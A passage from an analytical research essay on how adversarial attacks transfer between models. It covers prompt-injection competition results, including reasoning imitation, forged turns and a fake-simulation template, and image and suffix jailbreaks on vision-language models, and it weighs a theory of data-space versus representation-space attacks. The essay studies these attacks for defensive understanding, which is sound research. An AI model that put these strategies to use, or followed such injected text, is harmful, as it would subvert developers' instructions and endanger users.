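Attack strategies transfer more widely than exact strings. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts in the 2026 competition into 27 types. The most successful type, in which the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning, was among the three best against OpenAI's models, against Claude models and against open models. Other types included false formatting boundaries, forged conversation turns and invented error messages. In the 2025 competition, attackers succeeded against every model and in every scenario with variants of one strategy, which was to replace the developer's instructions with false ones.

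More capable models weren't reliably safer, which is what we would expect if these attacks exploit abilities that models need. Across the 13 models of 2026, scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31, not statistically significant).

However, knowing a good strategy gave participants only a slight advantage. Attempts that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 3.2 per cent for all attempts. The average attempt combined about four strategies, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate. Still, the small difference suggests that success depended mostly on the details of the text, which an attacker may have to work out again for each model.

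Attack templates are more general than exact strings but more specific than strategies. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical text. In the largest group, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied fake controls for it. The group's 63 attacks together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several families.

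That is impressive for one template, but it doesn't mean that every version worked on all nine models. The 63 recorded successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. One participant wrote all 63, evidently by trying the template on one combination after another, and the count excludes failed attempts.

The 2025 competition measured a single template more directly. The attacker fills in only the harmful task, and the template caused violations in 45 to 58 per cent of scenarios on three Gemini models and in 33 per cent on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The template is therefore both universal and transferable. However, these five models were not the most robust in the competition, and most other attacks worked only for a particular scenario and model.

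Attackers, as well as attacks, can transfer between models. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a language model to write injections against GPT-5.6-Terra. Without retraining, it succeeded within ten attempts in 21.8 to 95.4 per cent of test cases on six other models. People also carry their skills from one model to the next. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have raised its measured success rate, presumably because participants had already practised their attacks.

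### Readable attacks and natural images

An image researcher might object that a deceptive email is not an adversarial example. Faint noise makes a classifier misidentify a picture. An injection adds a message that a person can also read, and the model goes wrong by following that message rather than by misreading it.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites one definition of adversarial examples that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, which includes prompt injections. Image researchers don't always require tiny pixel changes either. *SCOOTER* (2025) presents a method for having people rate "unrestricted" adversarial images, whose changes exceed the usual pixel budget.

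The objection does expose a problem with the comparison, however, because readable text and pixel noise differ in both the medium and the kind of attack. It would be fairer to compare readable text with images that mislead classifiers through their visible content, such as a photograph with the name of the wrong object written across it. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) uses this trick to test vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

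Hendrycks and colleagues found images of this kind without altering any. They downloaded photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on two versions of the ResNet-50 classifier. They kept a photograph only if both versions mislabelled all ten croppings of it and gave the correct label a probability of 15 per cent or less. People then picked out clear pictures of a single object. The resulting collection, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs, and people label about 90 per cent of them correctly.

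DenseNet-121, a classifier that was not used to select these photographs, labelled only about 2 per cent of them correctly, although ordinary classifiers get at least 90 per cent right on normal pictures of the same classes. The failure rate of about 98 per cent is slightly above the average for OPS and well above the best result in the 2026 competition. So if both language and image attacks may use inputs that work through their content, language attacks no longer transfer better, at least compared with attacks on classifiers of that period.

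ImageNet-A does make image attacks look more transferable in some ways. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack, whereas an injection has to trigger a particular action. The photographs also passed a stricter test on their source model than the competition attacks, which needed to succeed only once. And an attacker has to search for a natural adversarial example, since a given photograph can't be turned into one. Hendrycks and colleagues began with 81,413 dragonfly photographs, of which 8,925 (about one in nine) passed the ResNet-50 filter. They kept 80, though they could have chosen hundreds more.

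The transfer rate is high partly because classifiers learn the same shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, because each pair often appears together. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues tested this explanation with object-detection models, which locate the object and so depend less on the background. The best of these labelled 53.95 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly, more than any earlier classifier trained on ImageNet. Like a plain-language attack, an attack through a misleading background therefore relies on something the models learned in common, and it can succeed even if their gradients don't match.

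Naturally difficult text transferred less well at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples that the language model BERT got wrong did not reliably fool the weaker GPT-1. But those examples came from filtering a dataset, not from attempts to exploit instruction-following, which neither model had been trained to do.

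## The view that transfer depends on where in the model the attack acts

Vision-language models accept both images and text, so researchers can compare image attacks and text attacks on the same model. In 2024, two research groups found that images that jailbroke one vision-language model almost never jailbroke another, while optimised text suffixes sometimes did. Earlier results from image classifiers had suggested that images would transfer jailbreaks better than text.

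In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed that transfer depends less on the medium, text or images, than on where the attack acts. A neural network turns its input into activations, lists of numbers that represent the input internally and that later layers use to work out the answer. A data-space attack changes the raw input, which all models receive in the same form. A representation-space attack changes the activations, where each model encodes the input in its own way. They claim that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks do not unless the two models' representations line up.

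### Two networks with the same outputs and different activations

Their argument starts from a simplified network that produces a single number:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the representation of the input x, a list of H numbers, and w is a list of H weights. The dot means that the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. To make a second network, take any invertible matrix Q, which is a transformation that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo, and set

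φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀ w,

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. The second network scrambles the representation and then reads it with weights that compensate for the scrambling. Its output is therefore the same as the first network's for every input:

w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀ Q Q⁻¹ φ(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose an attacker finds a change δ to the input x that damages the first network's output. The second network gives the same output as the first on every input, including x + δ, so a data-space attack transfers perfectly.

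If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ. Adding the same δ to the second network's representation changes its output by w̃ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The two changes are equal only if δ and Qδ have the same component along w, which an arbitrary Q generally does not preserve.

To work out how much damage usually survives, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection, which turns the whole space but preserves lengths and angles. If the attack may have length ε at most, the most damaging choice against the first network points in the direction of w, and it changes the output by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The transfer ratio is the damage to the second network divided by the damage to the first:

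R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In two dimensions this is easy to picture. A rotation by 60 degrees preserves half of the damage, a rotation by 90 degrees preserves none, and a rotation by 180 degrees makes the attack push the second network's output the opposite way. A random rotation is equally likely to send w in any direction, so R averages 0, and half the time the attack pushes the wrong way.

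With thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to w. R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of R² is 1/H. R has mean zero, so its variance is also 1/H. The average absolute value of R is about √(2/(πH)).

Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have H = 4096. The average size of R is then about 0.012, which means that the second network typically feels little more than 1 per cent of the attack's force. Gupta and colleagues also give a limit on the chance of a much larger value:

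P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

For t = 0.1 the exponent is about −20.5, and the chance that the attack keeps at least a tenth of its force is below 3 in a billion. Only this chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, though Gupta and colleagues describe the harm itself as falling that way. The average harm falls as one over the square root of H, so a representation four times as large only halves it.

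The algebra is sound, but each half of the result depends heavily on an assumption. Data-space attacks transfer perfectly because the two networks agree on every input, including adversarial ones. Real models trained on similar data agree mainly on ordinary inputs, and transfer experiments measure whether they also agree on adversarial ones. Representation-space attacks fail to transfer because the rotation is random. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Real networks may also differ by much less, as when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

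### Tests on classifiers and language models

In their first test, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers, differing only in random seed, on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each classifier labelled about 95 per cent of pictures correctly. They then searched for a single perturbation that would cause 20 pictures of one class to be labelled as another class chosen in advance. In one version of the experiment they added the perturbation to the pixels, and in the other they added it to the activations at one of four layers, which the remaining layers then processed.

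The pixel perturbations worked on the other classifiers about as often as on their source models, or slightly less often. The activation perturbations transferred far less, and mostly hardly at all. Making them larger strengthened them on the source model but did not improve transfer, nor did building them on as many as seven networks at once. Perturbations at the first of the four layers did occasionally transfer, perhaps because the networks' representations were still fairly similar at that depth.

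The comparison is clean because both versions use the same networks, pictures and attacker's goal. The ten networks also share an architecture and a training set, so they are about as alike as separately trained models can be. This similarity should make it easy for pixel attacks to transfer, and it makes the activation attacks' failure to transfer stronger evidence that transfer depends on where the attack acts.

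Gupta and colleagues tested language models with soft prompts. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. In a soft prompt, the attacker optimises embeddings directly, without requiring them to match any real token. The researchers placed 80 of these embeddings in front of harmful requests. They used eight models in three groups, and all models in a group had embeddings of the same length, so a soft prompt built on one would fit into the others in its group. The soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were built on, though results varied a good deal between runs, but they almost never worked on another model.

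That outcome is not very surprising. Nothing in separate training makes two models use the same position in an embedding for the same thing, so a Llama embedding is unlikely to have the same meaning in a Qwen model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the erratic success on the source models also limits what the experiment can show.

Another experiment is more informative because the view predicts that the attacks will transfer. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, and many worked as well on the other models as on their source model.

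Gupta and colleagues used 100 passages of web text to measure how similar the models' activations were. They first used cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The average over the passages was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned variants and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models. They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. CKA was above 0.99 among the fine-tuned variants. Some independent pairs also scored as high as 0.99, but others scored around 0.4.

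The rotation argument explains how CKA can be high even when soft prompts fail to transfer. If one model's representations are a rotated copy of another's, the distances and angles between inputs are the same in both, so CKA is exactly 1. Yet with 4,096 dimensions, an attack on the representation would keep only about 1 per cent of its strength. Such an attack transfers only if the same numbers in the same positions represent the same thing in both models. Among the models tested, only those derived from a common ancestor came close to this.

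Gupta and colleagues warn that if the representations of different models converge as the models grow, as some researchers argue, a single representation attack might work on all of them. Convergence as measured by CKA would not be enough for that. There is also some evidence against convergence, at least between vision and language. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. However, we can infer little from this about whether two language models converge with each other.

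### Pictures and suffixes tried on the same models

Most openly available vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called the projector converts these into the kind of embeddings the language model uses, and the language model processes them together with the text. Researchers call this design adapter-based.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on more than 40 vision-language models. They used gradients to optimise each image to make a model answer many different harmful requests. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other. This held whether or not the source and target models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not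 the language model had gone through safety training.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimising an image on several models at once did not help it transfer to other models, although this often helps with classifiers. They optimised images against three different groups of eight models. This took about as many steps as attacking a single model, and each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it.

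Attacks did transfer between near-copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues took a model with the same starting weights as the source and trained it on additional data, an image built on the source raised that model's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The source reached about 87.5 per cent. Training the source model further on the same data gradually weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the image raised the score only to about 40 per cent, from 30 per cent without an attack. But images built on eight models closely related to the target brought the score near the maximum.

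The second group compared pictures and text directly. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon-7B, which has a different design called early fusion. It converts a picture into 1,024 tokens and processes them in the same sequence as text tokens. The group built universal pictures and universal GCG strings on this model and tried both on two others, with 80 harmful requests that they had not used in the search. The table gives success rates in per cent.

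| Attack | Chameleon-7B (source) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Universal pictures, six versions | 27.5–72.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GCG, built on 1 request | 17.5 | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| GCG, built on 10 requests | 50.0 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| GCG, built on 20 requests | 46.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The pictures were the stronger attack on the source model but had no effect on the other models. The difference between 8.8 and 10.0 per cent on LLaVA-1.6 is only one request. GCG transferred better but inconsistently, and the string built on 20 requests did slightly worse on LLaVA-1.6 than no attack.

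Chameleon's conversion of pictures into tokens has no usable gradient, so during the search Rando and colleagues replaced it with one of two versions of a small network that imitates it. In a separate test, with each picture made for one request, they switched the normal conversion back on. The success rate of pictures made with one version then fell from 70.0 per cent to zero on Chameleon-7B itself, so we can learn nothing about transfer from their failure on other models. Pictures made with the other version still worked for 47.5 per cent of requests on Chameleon-7B, which makes them a fair test of transfer. They too mostly failed on other models, working for 0 per cent of requests on Chameleon-30B and 10.0 per cent on LLaVA-1.6.

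Gupta and colleagues then ran the half of the experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues had left out. They took 16 adapter-based models from the same family, optimised GCG suffixes on two at a time and tested them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, sometimes for the same suffix. They tended to be higher when the source and target models contained the same language model, while the vision encoder seemed not to matter. Some successful suffixes produced harmful answers worded quite differently from the text they had been optimised to produce, so they apparently suppressed refusal in general instead of forcing a particular opening.

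The models received no image in this test, so it measures transfer between the language models inside them, some of which are near-copies of each other. But image attacks had failed to transfer even between models that contained the same language model, so text attacks do transfer better than image attacks, at least in this family.

### Are pixels a representation?

Gupta and colleagues fit these results into their account by treating image attacks as a kind of representation-space attack. This contradicts the definitions in their own proof. An attacker who alters pixels changes the input x, and every model receives the same altered file. If two vision-language models computed the same function, the proof would guarantee that image jailbreaks transfer perfectly between them.

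Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model inside a vision-language model, text is the data, while a picture is more like direct interference with its activations, comparable to a brain implant. This has some merit, since the projector outputs embeddings that, like those in a soft prompt, need not match any word. But an attacker who uses a soft prompt inserts the same numbers into both models. An attacker who uses a picture supplies the same pixels, which each model's own encoder and projector turn into different numbers. The random-rotation calculation therefore applies to soft prompts but not to pictures.

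In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues took the embeddings of a picture after the projector and optimised noise on them, using only the language model. The resulting attacks transferred to other vision-language models. This is a difficulty for the view because, under the definitions in the proof, these are representation-space attacks, and they transfer on the same kind of model where a data-space attack fails.

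They think the noise transfers because the language models' representations are similar enough, and that the projector stops attacks on pixels. There is good evidence for the second claim. Schaeffer and colleagues had compared models that started from identical weights but followed different training schedules. In one schedule, developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model. In the other, they train both together from the start. Images built on a model trained jointly from the start had no effect on a model whose projector was first trained alone, even when the researchers used eight closely related source models.

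The evidence for similar representations is weaker. When Gupta and colleagues compared the models on 100 ordinary pictures, cosine similarity just after the projector was low for every pair, although CKA was high for some groups. Models with the same language model represented the pictures in nearly the same way only in the final layer. So the noise just after the projector transferred even though the representations there had low cosine similarity, the measure that mattered for soft prompts.

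Chameleon also fits the account poorly. It has no projector, and images reach its main network as tokens, much as text does, yet adversarial images still failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues suppose that the Chameleon models also have dissimilar representations of images, but tested only adapter-based models.

A simpler interpretation needs only the first half of the proof, that an attack on the input transfers when both models compute the same function on the attacked input. Vision-language models learn to identify the same things in ordinary pictures, but nothing in their training ensures that a picture of apparent noise will have the same effect on whether they answer a harmful request. If this is right, altered pixels should transfer much better when the attacker wants to change what the model identifies in a picture than when the attacker wants it to answer a harmful request.

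### Pictures that change what the model sees

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered pictures so that a model would describe each one as if it were a different picture. They used 1,000 pairs, each with a starting picture and a goal picture, and kept to the usual pixel budget of 16. Their source models were three versions of CLIP, a public vision encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They searched for a perturbation that would make the encoders' output for the starting picture resemble their output for the goal picture. Each commercial model then described the altered picture and the goal picture, and a judge model scored how similar the two descriptions were, with a score above 0.5 counting as a success.

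Older methods succeeded on at most 1 per cent of pairs against these commercial models. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the two newer attacks for which the change over time is easiest to follow.

| Target model | 2025 attack, in the retest | Yuan and colleagues, three encoders | Yuan and colleagues, one encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4 | 44.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2 | 76.8 | 23.0 |
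| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8 | 50.8 | 14.0 |

The 2025 attack comes from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, which reported success rates of 95 per cent on GPT-4o, 78 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 29 per cent on Claude 3.5. If the two tests are comparable, OpenAI's and Google's newer models are harder to fool in this way than their older ones, while Anthropic's are easier.

Even 44.5 per cent is a strong result for targeted attacks on some of the leading closed models of early 2026. But the attacker doesn't have to overcome any refusal, because describing a picture is a harmless request, and the model processes its encoder's output as usual. That fits another of Yuan and colleagues' findings. Versions of the same three models that reason at length before answering were fooled at nearly the same rates (46.1, 74.0 and 51.0 per cent), presumably because the error occurs before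 the reasoning starts.

Such an attack might also get past an unfamiliar projector. If the target's encoder represents the altered picture much as it would an ordinary picture of the goal object, its output is of a kind the projector was trained to handle, and the projector passes it on correctly. A jailbreak picture of the sort Schaeffer and colleagues built has to produce an unusual effect in the language model, so it depends on details of how one projector handles unusual input. Nobody has checked this inside the closed models, but the drop in success when the attack uses a single encoder is consistent with this explanation, because using three encoders forces the attacker to rely on features that all of them detect.

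### Image jailbreaks that do transfer

If an attack's goal matters more than its medium, image jailbreaks might also transfer, provided they work through something all the models can recognise, such as writing. FigStep, an earlier attack, displays the harmful request as text in a picture, so it uses plain language even though the input is an image. In one benchmark, it succeeded on an average of 66.5 per cent of requests across five open models, compared with 40.6 per cent for the bare requests.

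Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, got a similar effect from gradient search. They optimised a universal image on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, while randomly moving, turning and resizing it and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The resulting image contained patterns resembling letters. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, it succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time on average across five other open models, compared with 6.0 per cent without an attack. Two earlier kinds of optimised image did no better on those models than no attack, although one of them worked for 70 per cent of requests on its source model.

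Part of this effect comes from a text instruction that Cui and colleagues send with the picture, and they measured its share on four of the target models. On one of them, LLaVA-1.6, the instruction succeeded 91 per cent of the time without any picture. On the other three, it averaged about 4 per cent alone and 46 per cent with the picture, so most of the success there came from adding the picture. A picture made without the constraints on its appearance reached only about 13 per cent on the same three models. Against three small commercial models, the gain was smaller, from 20.0 to 32.3 per cent.

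Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, studied why the ordinary optimised pictures are so fragile. The jailbreak failed when they changed a picture's pixels slightly, or the source model's weights by as little as 0.0002. In an early layer of the model, the attack stopped working once they mixed in more than about 10 per cent of the activations from a normal picture, while near the end it survived a mixture with 40 per cent. The attack relied on coarse structure at first, then increasingly on fine detail as the search went on. This looks like the overfitting that spoils the plain iterated attack on classifiers, and it suggests that the failures of 2024 were partly due to the method used.

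Lin and colleagues' remedy, which corrects both tendencies, helped only a little. With one try per request, attack images made using LLaVA-1.5, with or without the remedy, succeeded 26 to 55 per cent of the time on three adapter-based models, 1 to 4 per cent on two models that Lin and colleagues class as early-fusion, and 0 to 3 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The figures for the adapter-based models probably overstate the attack's effect, because one of those models, LLaVA-1.6, answered 21 to 80 per cent of harmful requests without any attack in Cui and colleagues' tests, depending on the test set.

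The newest results, from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, are far higher. Pictures built on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6 per cent on Gemma-3-12B. When the requests were plain text, the same models answered only about 5 per cent of them. On GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pictures succeeded 41.9 and 47.1 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 and 19.7 per cent for FigStep.

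These rates don't measure transfer alone, because for each target Zhang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on that target's responses to earlier jailbreak pictures and used them to steer the search. But they also ran Lin and colleagues' method on the two open targets, and it reached 66.1 and 74.6 per cent without such help. It did slightly better on Gemma than on the source model, which is surprising if the attack depends on its source's peculiarities.

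These rates are hard to reconcile with the near-total failure that Schaeffer and colleagues reported. The models are newer, and in the transfer tests Zhang and colleagues optimised a picture for one request at a time, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues sought one picture that would work for every request. Gupta and colleagues had already noted that the image attacks known to transfer differed from their own in similar ways. Some changed the picture's meaning, some provoked toxic language in general instead of an answer to the request, and some pursued a single goal. They could not tell which of these differences was decisive. Cui and colleagues' picture is universal and still transfers, so universality alone doesn't prevent transfer.

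### Shared input and shared responses

The view also faces the opposite problem, because a shared input space is clearly not sufficient for transfer. An optimised text suffix is a data-space attack in the strictest sense, since every model receives the same characters. Yet suffixes often fail on models from other families, and in Gupta and colleagues' own experiment some suffixes had no effect on some of the 14 targets. The plain iterated attack on classifiers also acts on shared input, and it transfers poorly too.

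Acting on shared input isn't strictly necessary for transfer either, because soft prompts transferred among the fine-tuned Llama models. But outside attackers have no alternative, since users of a commercial chatbot can send it text and pictures but can't change its activations directly. Every transfer attack on such a system acts on shared input, so the distinction between data space and representation space can't explain why some of these attacks succeed and others fail. The difference must depend on how similarly the target and source models respond to the altered input.

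The view does matter in practice for closely related models. A company that fine-tunes a public vision-language model for its product keeps much of the original representation, and an attacker can download the original and other models derived from it. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with eight close relatives resembles this situation, and its attack images worked almost as well on another model as on the models they were built on.

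## Whether the success rates measure the same thing

The best image attack transfers at 96.5 per cent and the strings tried on GPT-5 at below 2 per cent, but the two figures come from very different tests. The image attack only had to make an undefended classifier give any wrong label, while the strings had to make a well-defended agent carry out one particular action. Published rates also differ in how many failures would have happened without an attack, how researchers judge success, and how many tries the attacker gets.

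### One chosen label instead of any wrong label

Targeted attacks are the image attacks closest to prompt injections. Wang and colleagues tested them on the same classifiers as the untargeted attacks, again building the images on ResNet-50. They also tested them on a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on attacked images. The table gives success rates in per cent.

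| Targeted attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average, seven undefended models | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Everywhere Attack | 99.8 | 64.2 | 23.0 | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 77.6 | 0.2 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 19.7 | 13.0 | 23.7 | 45.2 |

SU optimises the whole picture together with a random crop of it. It always fools the source model but almost never fools ViT. L2T, which learns which transformations to apply to the picture in each round, does far better. It was designed for untargeted attacks, but in Wang and colleagues' results it beats Everywhere Attack, which they call the state of the art, on all seven undefended classifiers.

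Requiring a chosen label instead of any wrong label lowers the average success rate most for OPS, from 96.5 to 23.7 per cent. L2T's average falls only from 85.5 to 77.6 per cent, partly because targeted attacks run for 300 rounds instead of ten. On one classifier, Visformer, L2T succeeds more often when the label is chosen (93.6 per cent) than when any wrong label counts (88.0 per cent). Every targeted success is also a wrong label, so the extra rounds must account for that result.

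The success rates of nearly all targeted attacks drop to about zero on the adversarially trained classifier. The exception is OPS, which oddly succeeds 45.2 per cent of the time there, more often than on any of the undefended models. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, and it would be unwise to rely on the result until someone repeats the test.

A jailbreak falls somewhere between an untargeted and a targeted image attack. If a model can only refuse or comply, a jailbreak resembles an untargeted attack, because any failure to refuse gives the attacker what they want, just as any error by a two-label classifier produces the label the attacker wants. But a model that stops refusing may still write something too vague or irrelevant to be useful to the attacker. An injection that has to trigger a specific email or payment is closer to a targeted attack.

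### Failures that happen without an attack

Classifiers also mislabel some unaltered pictures. The benchmark's formula counts every wrong label on an attacked picture as a success, including those the target would have given without the attack.

Many of the errors counted as successful attacks on the adversarially trained classifier seem not to be caused by the perturbations. Nearly all untargeted attacks succeed on it between 38 and 51 per cent of the time, however well they transfer to other models. The plain iterated attack fools VGG-16 on 36.5 per cent of pictures and the adversarially trained model on 39.7 per cent. An attack called LTP fools VGG-16 on 99.8 per cent and the adversarially trained model on 41.1 per cent. If the perturbations were causing the adversarially trained model's errors, we would expect LTP to cause many more of them than the plain iterated attack does.

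The likely explanation is that this classifier gets about 40 per cent of the pictures wrong without any attack. Wang and colleagues don't report its error rate on clean pictures, so this is an inference, but the targeted results support it. Targeted success rates on this classifier are close to zero, and they need almost no correction because a model with a thousand possible labels rarely outputs the attacker's label by chance.

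If b is the share of pictures that the target gets wrong without an attack and s is the share it gets wrong under attack, the corrected rate is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

This is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong, provided it never corrects a wrong one. With b at 39 per cent, the plain iterated attack's 39.7 per cent becomes about 1 per cent, and MEF's 47.6 per cent becomes 14 per cent. Only OPS and DRA clearly succeed against this classifier. OPS's rate falls from 60.9 to 36 per cent, and the rate for DRA, which fine-tunes the source model before attacking it, falls from 70.8 to 52 per cent.

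The correction is much smaller for undefended classifiers, at least when the attack is strong. ViT misclassifies only 7.5 per cent of pictures under the plain iterated attack, so its ordinary error rate is probably no higher than that, and OPS's success rate would still exceed 89 per cent after correction. But most of the plain attack's 7.5 per cent might be ordinary errors.

The benchmark's averages are a poor guide for the same reason. They combine results on the source model, the undefended classifiers and five defences. The plain iterated attack averages 27.7 per cent across all of these, but 19.6 per cent on the undefended classifiers other than the source model.

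Some studies avoid the problem by reporting how far accuracy falls. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* measures the drop from the BERT classifier's accuracy on clean reviews, which was about 92 per cent. The triggers also cut accuracy by 18 to 34 per cent on a classifier trained on a different set of film reviews.

Language models also answer some harmful requests without any attack. GPT-4 complied with 8.0 per cent of the bare requests in the tests by Zou and colleagues, so correction lowers the better Vicuna suffix's success rate from 34.5 per cent to about 29. The effect is larger for FigStep, which displays the request as text in a picture. Its success rate falls from 66.5 per cent to about 44, because the five models answered 40.6 per cent of the same requests in plain text.

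The formula's assumption is less likely to hold for language models, because an attack can also make a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. One of the GCG strings that Rando and colleagues tried on LLaVA-1.6 had a slightly lower success rate than no attack, so its corrected rate would be negative. A better method is to compare the model's replies to each request with and without the attack, and count only the changes from refusal to compliance. Neither method can be used for the jailbreaks that Xu and colleagues transferred between models, because their paper doesn't report how the three target models respond to the requests without a jailbreak.

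### Scoring a reply

A program can check a classifier's label against the correct one, but someone or something has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The simplest method is to search the reply for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and count the attack as successful if there are none. But jailbreaks often make models less competent, so a reply without a refusal may still contain nothing harmful or even relevant. For this reason, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, instead had GPT-4o-mini rate each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

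Judge models also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues compared several with human labels on 300 examples. A panel of cooperating models produced a success rate only 0.34 percentage points from the human figure, while a single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66 points. Some judges mistook an agreeable opening word for compliance or misjudged harmful content in fiction. The gaps in success rate can understate how often the judges were wrong, because wrongly counted successes and failures cancel out in the total.

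A judge that counts some failed attacks as successes can make transfer look better than it is. Suppose an attack works on 50 per cent of requests to the source model and 5 per cent of requests to the target, and the judge counts a tenth of the failures on each model as successes. The measured rates are then 55 and 14.5 per cent, so the attack appears to work about a quarter as often on the target as on the source, when it actually works a tenth as often.

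The number of replies sampled per prompt matters even more. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled ten replies from each of 20 open models to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score across the ten replies and its success by its highest score, counting it as successful if that score reached 0.5.

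Both measures are reasonable, but they give very different percentages. If each reply from the target model independently had a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of ten would be harmful 40 per cent of the time. If the chance was 50 per cent on the source model, at least one of ten would almost always be harmful. The attack would then seem to keep 40 per cent of its strength on the target when researchers count sets of ten replies, compared with 10 per cent when they count single replies.

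Methods that generate a new prompt each time add another source of randomness. Xu and colleagues used each method to generate ten prompts for the same question and measured how much the outcomes varied. For ReNeLLM, which disguises the request as a harmless task, the standard deviation averaged 0.44. The maximum for outcomes that are either success or failure is 0.5, so a single prompt is weak evidence of how well this method works.

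### Budgets and attempts

A larger ε, the limit on how much an attacker can change an image, gives the search more freedom, as does a longer suffix. But there is no known way to convert 16 steps of brightness into a number of tokens. The limit on ε is also meant to keep people from noticing the change, while a user who adds a suffix doesn't need to hide it.

Even two image studies with the same ε may differ in ways that affect transfer. Wang and colleagues point out that some researchers test perturbations stored as exact decimal numbers, although a real attacker would have to save an ordinary image file, which rounds them. The popular library torchvision has also replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may be attacking different models. Many recent attacks calculate gradients for many altered copies of the image in each round, so ten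 rounds can take far more computation than ten rounds of an attack that uses one copy.

Jailbreaks vary just as widely in how much computation they need. On one Llama model, LLM-Adaptive, which had the highest transfer rate in Xu and colleagues' tests, used about 444,000 tokens per attack, while CodeAttacker's fixed template used about 900. This difference matters less for transfer than it might seem, because the attacker can do the heavy computation on a private copy of the source model. The target's owner could notice the number of messages sent to the target, and the fields differ most in that number. The image benchmark tries each finished picture once, while some of the highest success rates for suffix attacks come from tests that allow a hundred tries per request.

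### Word substitutions between text classifiers

Many of these differences disappear if we compare image classifiers with text classifiers instead of chatbots. In both cases, the attacker makes limited changes that should preserve the meaning, any wrong label counts as a success, and no judge is needed.

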